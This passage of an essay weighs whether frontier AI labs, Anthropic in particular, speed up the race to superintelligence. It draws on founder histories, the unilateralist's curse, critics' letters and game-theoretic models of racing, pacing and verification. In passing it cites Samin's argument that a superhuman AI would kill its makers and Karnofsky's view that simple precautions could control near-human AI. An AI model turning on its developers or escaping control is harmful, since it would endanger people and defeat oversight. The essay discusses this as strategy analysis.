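Anthropic waits 14 days before using new models for capabilities research, a use that is now speeding up AI development. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's model themselves and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is limited because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his waiting periods would not add that much time. These figures measure how far a lab can slow down while staying in the race, but not how fast the race would be without that lab.

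### Did Anthropic's founders speed up AI?

The only evidence on whether the benefit outweighs the harm of a faster race is historical. One critic argues that Anthropic's founders acted as "moderate accelerationists" from the beginning, and that no safety work they did could make up for it.

The case starts before Anthropic existed. Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. In January 2020, he and several future co-founders published research on *scaling laws*, which describe how language models improve with more data, computing power and parameters. Amodei argued inside OpenAI for making the models bigger as fast as possible without releasing them immediately, to give the company a lead it could use for safety. But OpenAI gave customers access to GPT-3 in June 2020. Other companies noticed, and DeepMind put more resources into language models as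 a result. The journalist Karen Hao concluded from her reporting that nobody else was willing to spend without limit on this approach until ChatGPT had succeeded. The critic guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and that Amodei's group removed most of the obstacles.

The second part of the case is that Anthropic's own releases each gave competitors something to match. In 2023 it offered a model that could read about 75,000 words at once, several times as much as ChatGPT could. In 2024 it released a model that many programmers preferred for large projects, and then one of the first agents that could operate a computer. One forum commenter guessed in 2023 that Anthropic's presence over the previous nine months had brought advanced AI three to five months closer, and expected the effect to compound.

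One reply is that the effect is real but small when there are many competitors, because each is already under pressure from all the others. An early investor made a similar point about money, arguing that Anthropic would have raised just as much without backers who cared about safety. That lowers d for the individual investor's decision, but not for Anthropic's. *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative* includes the argument that OpenAI would not have spent more on safety if Anthropic hadn't existed, and may have spent more because Anthropic did exist. Such a spillover could outweigh the acceleration, but it wouldn't show that there was no acceleration.

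A bolder reply is that early acceleration made the world safer, which would make d negative. If researchers had waited, chips would have kept improving, and someone could later have scaled up much more suddenly, giving society less time to adjust. Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI in those years, thinks in hindsight that this effect was real and probably large. The critic answers that buying more chips leads manufacturers to make more, so building large models early doesn't simply use up a fixed supply.

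Much of the historical case is about OpenAI, so not all of it can count as a cost of founding Anthropic. GPT-3 already existed when the founders left. If they had stayed, they might have made OpenAI faster and left the industry with one fewer competitor. Stopping Anthropic now also wouldn't undo the acceleration it caused in 2023. One position in *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* is that Anthropic did significantly shorten the time to advanced AI, but that this effect is no longer significant and isn't decisive for judging its current strategy.

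The effect is unlikely to have become negligible, though, now that Anthropic shares the lead. According to the same forum post, the answer depends on how many companies are seriously trying to automate AI research. If there are only two or three, each puts a lot of pressure on the others, and Anthropic's pressure on OpenAI may be the main way it speeds up the race. The success that raised Anthropic's p since 2023 has probably raised its d as well. A defender who uses today's p can't combine it with the d of the much smaller company Karnofsky was writing about.

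## What happens when every lab believes it is the safest?

Any lab that trusts itself more than its rivals can use the argument for Lab A. A reader of Karnofsky's blog warned him that every company would think it could be the careful one and treat this as a reason to keep making its models more powerful. Karnofsky agreed that this was a concern.

Suppose one lab is already building dangerous AI, with a 30% risk of catastrophe if it is first. Three founders are each thinking about starting another. Each believes that its own system would carry a 15% risk and everyone else's 30%. Each expects a 25% chance of being first and accepts that a new lab adds 1.5 points to everyone's risk by speeding up the race. So each founder does the same sum:

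25% × 15 points − 1.5 points = 2.25 points of risk removed

All three enter. But they are wrong about themselves, and their systems are exactly as risky as the existing lab's.

| | Chance of catastrophe | Catastrophes in 400 races |
|---|---|---|
| No new labs | 30% | 120 |
| What each founder expected from entering alone | 27.75% | 111 |
| What happens when all three enter | 34.5% | 138 |

Each of the three labs adds risk by accelerating development, with no safety gain to offset it. Seeing the others enter doesn't change any founder's mind, because each thinks the total risk is 30.75% with their own lab in the race and 33% without it. They attribute 3 points of risk to acceleration by the other two labs and still credit their own with a 2.25-point reduction. At least two of the three founders must be wrong, since their labs can't each be 15 points safer than the others, but a founder can't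 tell from the calculation whether they are one of them.

### How honest founders can all be wrong

This can happen even if the founders aren't vain. With these numbers, a new lab reduces risk only if its margin is above 6 points. Suppose 20 groups could each start a lab, none would be safer than the existing one, and each makes an honest estimate of its own margin with a typical error (standard deviation) of 5 points. The 20 estimates will average about zero, so the groups as a whole are not biased. But about two of the estimates will be above 6 points by luck, and the groups that made them will start labs. On average, those groups will believe their margin is more than 8 points.

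Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg described the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It arises when several well-meaning people can each do something that affects everyone, and each decides separately whether it would do good. Since one person is enough to make it happen, the person who most overestimates its value decides for everybody. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that people in this position should be less willing to act alone than their own judgement suggests.

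The comparison with AI labs is imperfect. A second scientist who reveals the same secret does little extra harm, but every new lab does more harm by speeding up the race. But staying out achieves less for a founder, because at least one lab will still be racing, whereas the scientists can keep the virus secret if they all stay quiet. Pooling opinions is also harder for founders. The scientists can vote because they are all judging the same act, but each founder is judging a different lab, and the people who know enough to check the estimate often work for competitors. Founders may also become extremely rich, which gives them a reason, apart from honest error, to overestimate how safe their lab is.

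The unilateralist's curse also applies when any one person can block something good. An agreement to slow down needs almost every leading lab to join, so the lab with the lowest opinion of the others can block it by refusing to join.

### Founders and the developers they distrusted

Several of today's labs began with people who feared AI and distrusted someone already building it. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which they founded with several others that December. Google already owned DeepMind, whose co-founder Shane Legg had said in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century.

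OpenAI's founders soon distrusted each other too. In September 2017, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and so thought it a bad idea to give OpenAI a structure that would let Musk become a dictator.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020. Dario Amodei told *Fortune* in 2023 that his group had believed that models would keep improving with more computing power and that they also needed alignment or safety work. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. His reasoning is much milder than Altman's email about Google, but it has the same structure.

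Musk registered xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause. In April he told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that OpenAI was training its AI to lie and that Google's co-founder Larry Page had not taken AI safety seriously enough. He promised a "maximum truth-seeking AI", which he thought would be unlikely to destroy people because they are an interesting part of the universe.

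Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. The founders named no rival in their announcement, but they promised that the company's work would be "insulated from short-term commercial pressures", which implies that other labs' work was not. They also said the company would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

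That makes four new competitors in nine years. The founders had different fears. Brockman and Sutskever worried about one person's power and Musk about dishonest AI, so more than one of them could have been right by his own standards. But they can't all have been right that their own lab was the least likely to cause human extinction. Founding intentions also don't seem to predict much about later practice, since the Future of Life Institute ranked Anthropic first and gave xAI a failing grade. A later founder may have learned from an earlier lab's failures, but OpenAI's founders also thought they were improving on what came before.

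### A letter from a former employee

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and later led a research infrastructure team. He quit around August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. He then had hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media, which strengthened some of his doubts. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), he accepts that Anthropic's founding premise was sincere and that Amodei cares deeply about the world, but he worries about how the premise affects people who believe it.

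If Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, there is an altruistic case for keeping it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong an argument Anthropic needed before it would risk falling behind. He says its strategy gradually changed from being unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, to staying near the frontier without accelerating it, to seeing progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He says competition also led Anthropic to compromise on safety policies. His examples are its weakened pause commitment and its recent reversal of a decision to drop "zero data retention", an arrangement under which an AI company does not store a business customer's data.

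A lab that believes it is the safest also has an incentive to think poorly of its rivals. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it doesn't trust others to lead, so that justification weakens as its opinion of them improves. In the running example, suppose A's presence adds 1.5 points to everyone's risk. If its rivals carry a 30% risk, its presence still lowers the total risk by 2.25 points on balance. If A discovered that they carried only 20%, that would be good news for the world, but A's margin would shrink to 5 points and its presence would raise the total risk by a quarter of a point. A therefore has a reason not to look very hard for evidence that its rivals are safer than it thought.

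Zarkesh thinks the same pressure acts on individuals. People who see themselves as altruists find it painful to consider that their work might be harmful, and he found it unsettling himself. His colleagues were intelligent and well-intentioned but shared his biases, and he didn't recognise how motivated his own reasoning was until he had left.

He gives Anthropic a lot of credit for its example on safety and openness, its alignment research, its work with politicians and making far more people aware of the risks. He also praises its recent sacrifices: letting outside evaluators in, delaying its next big training run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. He agrees that a competitive position gives a lab real influence. But he finds the company's overall effect hard to justify, because it has pushed the frontier forward, helped Chinese developers who train on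 its models' answers, and pressured OpenAI and Google to focus on self-improving AI. He is more worried by Anthropic's "dogmatic and hawkish views" of its competitors and of China, which he thinks have held back cooperation between companies and between countries.

Zarkesh's test case is the negotiation over how to slow down. OpenAI published figures for its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a possible basis for shared limits. Labs guard these numbers closely, and Zarkesh calls the disclosure a "true olive branch" because OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. He concedes that OpenAI may favour this measure because it would do well under it, and that perplexity is only a rough guide to how much harm a model could do. He argues that every proposal will face reasonable objections, and that even Anthropic may be unable to tell its objections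 apart from its competitive interests.

Anthropic responded days after Zarkesh updated the letter. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), its co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. The disclosure counts against Zarkesh's fear that Anthropic couldn't return a gesture of trust. The objections may be correct, since he makes one of them himself, but he also predicted them.

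Zarkesh thinks Anthropic is now in an extraordinary position to do good, and he doesn't ask it to close. He thinks it no longer needs to justify its existence with a pessimistic view of everyone else.

### What a safer lab owes everyone else

Nate Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), posted under his forum name, So8res, he says he is not confident about whether it is moral to build something that threatens everyone's life because you can do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility also takes on an even greater one, to do everything in their power to "change the circumstances".

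He doubts that Anthropic's leaders are doing so. In September 2026, the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject to whether Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, was mainly worried about Anthropic. Amodei came closest to answering when he said that the chance of things going wrong was not all that high. A company that says it races only because it can't stop the race has a particular duty to tell people plainly why somebody should stop it.

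Soares's argument doesn't require A's margin to be zero, and it can be used to test whether a lab really races for the sake of safety. Suppose A could sign an agreement that lowered every lab's risk by 5 points but guaranteed that A would lose. The total risk would fall from 26.25% to 25%, so A should sign. A should accept certain defeat in return for any reduction in its rivals' risk above 3.75 points, because its chance of winning lowers the total risk by only that much.

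If the rivals might break the agreement and return to a 30% risk after A has given up its chance, A should sign only if it is at least 75% sure that they will keep it. A lab that underrates its rivals' honesty could therefore refuse a good agreement while believing it was doing the right thing.

Mikhail Samin, who urged Anthropic's capabilities researchers to stop, goes further than Soares. He sees the race itself as the harm, and Anthropic as one of the companies in a race to kill everyone. He calls some of its research great, but thinks a frontier company's main contribution should have been making sure nobody builds superintelligence until it is safe, by supporting laws against the race and telling governments and the public what is coming. He also rejects the plan to have AI do the safety research, arguing that a superhuman system would kill its makers instead and a weaker one couldn't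 solve the problem. If he is right, no lab has a meaningful safety advantage, and every lab does harm by speeding up the race.

Samin's argument is weakest on the gap between those two systems. Karnofsky thinks there may be a period in which AI is roughly as capable as people, relatively simple precautions keep it under control, and a few months of its work amount to millions of person-years. If that period exists, it matters who is in charge then and what they use the time for. Samin's objection is much stronger if AI passes through the period in days.

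### A biased estimate doesn't mean a zero margin

The three founders did harm because their true margins were zero. If one of them had had a true margin of 10 points, that founder's lab would have removed 1 point on balance, despite overestimating its margin by half. Bias among people at a lab is therefore a reason to discount what they say in its favour, but it isn't evidence that the lab is no safer than its rivals.

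The size of the discount depends on how well labs can judge themselves. Suppose that labs' true margins average zero and typically vary by 5 points, and a founder estimates their own lab's margin at 15 points. If these estimates are typically wrong by 5 points, the best guess is half the founder's figure, or 7.5 points, which is enough to justify entering. If they are typically wrong by 10 points, the best guess is only 3 points, and the founder should stay out.

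Outsiders' opinions avoid part of the problem, and some of Anthropic's harshest critics accept that it is safer than its rivals. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) describes the company's strategy as racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, using up its lead on alignment research, and then gambling on a single act that would secure the world. The post calls this deeply flawed, partly because the lead is likely to be less than a month. But it also says that Anthropic's models are obviously better aligned in everyday use than OpenAI's, and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Gray Swan's tests of cheating, in which an OpenAI model did best, make the first claim less obvious. Another critic on LessWrong guessed that if an average AI company does 100 units of harm per dollar, Anthropic does 75. Both critics still oppose what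 Anthropic is doing, but their disagreement with its defenders is mostly about acceleration and what else the company could have done.

### Would the others stop too?

Karnofsky thinks, as in his playbook, that many AI developers are unworried and would race whatever Anthropic did. He therefore rejects the idea that they are caught in a coordination problem, in which everyone would like to slow down but nobody dares to go first. If they were, he told 80,000 Hours in July 2025, he would agree that racing is wrong in the way that littering is wrong. But he thinks the unworried developers would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew, because they would have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting. Even if everyone in the world who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies, he expected only a slight slowdown. He compared the situation to being in the wilderness with tigers that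 are trying to kill you, and said that if you fight back, "you didn't just defect in a prisoner's dilemma".

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks one lab's withdrawal would end the race, but a weaker one to the problem of the three founders. Karnofsky argued that his own choice to stay out correlates very little with other people's choices. But OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence all had founders who feared AI, distrusted an existing developer and decided to build it themselves. If people like them had all distrusted that reasoning, the industry might have had several fewer competitors.

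The heads of the leading labs have also begun to describe their position as a coordination problem. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. When asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, Hassabis replied, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In September, Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported Amodei's call to slow the frontier. It is easy to say such things while no agreement is on offer, and these four don't speak for every company that might take their place. Still, Karnofsky's picture of rivals who simply want to race fits the public evidence less well than it did in 2025.

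Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how much depends on the rivals' response. They write about states, but the logic also applies to companies. Supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is best whatever the other side does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of a race between both sides because of the catastrophic risks, and the value of racing alone because the winner may not gain lasting dominance. The payoffs to one side are then:

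| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3 | 0 |
| You race | 3 | 1 |

These numbers are meant only as a ranking. Taken literally, they still make racing slightly better if your choice has no effect on your rival's, since racing is never worse and is sometimes better. Holding back is better only if racing would make your rival more than one and a half times as likely to race. For example, if your rival has a 40% chance of racing when you hold back, holding back is better if your racing would raise that chance above 60%.

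Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such an effect is likely, because a country that races convinces others that they have to race too. They take no position on what to do about a rival who is certain to race, which is the case Karnofsky has in mind. They also argued in 2025 that states were not yet racing to AGI. The leading companies clearly are, so the question for them is whether restraint could get a rival to stop, which is harder than not provoking one to start. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum propose verifying what each side is doing and punishing cheating severely enough that it isn't worthwhile.

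### When mutual restraint can last

*Racing to Ruin* models two companies that can each permanently stop developing AI. Further development raises the risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. If each can see immediately when the other stops, neither develops AI beyond a certain point, even though both care only about profit. At that point, the rate of disaster catches up with the rate at which a company could raise its profits by continuing while its rival did not. A company that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too.

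This doesn't mean they stop early. In one of the paper's numerical examples, they continue until the rate of disaster reaches 0.8 per unit of time, compared with 0.3 if neither could take business from the other. Neither figure takes the public's losses into account.

The result changes when each company suspects that the other might be a "crazy type" that never stops:

- If trust is low, both companies race until disaster strikes, and there is no other equilibrium.
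- If trust is intermediate, they might stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If trust is high, two reasonable companies are very unlikely to race forever.

A low opinion of rivals can therefore cause the disaster that seemed to justify it. Two labs that would both stop if they understood each other will race to the end if each thinks the other is reckless. This is a mathematical version of Zarkesh's worry, and the harm doesn't depend on whether one lab is safer than the other. Better monitoring helps in the end but can hurt at first, because when labs learn of each other's actions somewhat sooner, each is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

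*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a later paper by the same economists, models companies that can slow down and speed up again. "Pacing" means developing no faster than safety knowledge advances, and whether pacing lasts depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead. The next table uses the profit assumptions from the paper's numerical examples. In the table, "hazard" means the average rate of disaster in a race that starts at the safe limit, adjusted for how much companies value the future.

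| Speed of safety progress, as a share of the fastest possible AI development | Only racing lasts | Racing or pacing can last | Racing everywhere can't last, but pacing can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | hazard below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | above 1 |
| 90% | hazard below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | above 0.2 |

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because a company gives up less growth while waiting for it. In the middle column, both companies would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about alone. In one example with a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races. Racing earns only 1.5% more, but that is enough to keep the race going.

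Karnofsky and Zarkesh can both be right in these terms. A company that doesn't believe in the danger will act as if the hazard were low and race whatever others do, as Karnofsky says. A company that believes in the danger may still race because it wrongly thinks its rivals don't. More evidence of danger would help with the first problem, and more contact between the labs would help with the second. Neither paper includes a safety margin, so the equations leave out an additional reason for a truly safer lab to keep going. Both papers also model only two companies, whereas Gan's common rule would have to include everyone who could take the lead.

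Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a company can hide its progress for six months, and safety advances at half the maximum speed of AI development, the company can gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed development before its rival reacts. Pacing then lasts only if rivals notice soon enough or the danger is great enough. The paper suggests shortening the delay by having evaluators such as METR work inside the companies. Rivals would need to know how capable the unreleased models are, but not how the company built them, so the evaluators wouldn't have to reveal the methods that Anthropic removed from METR's report.
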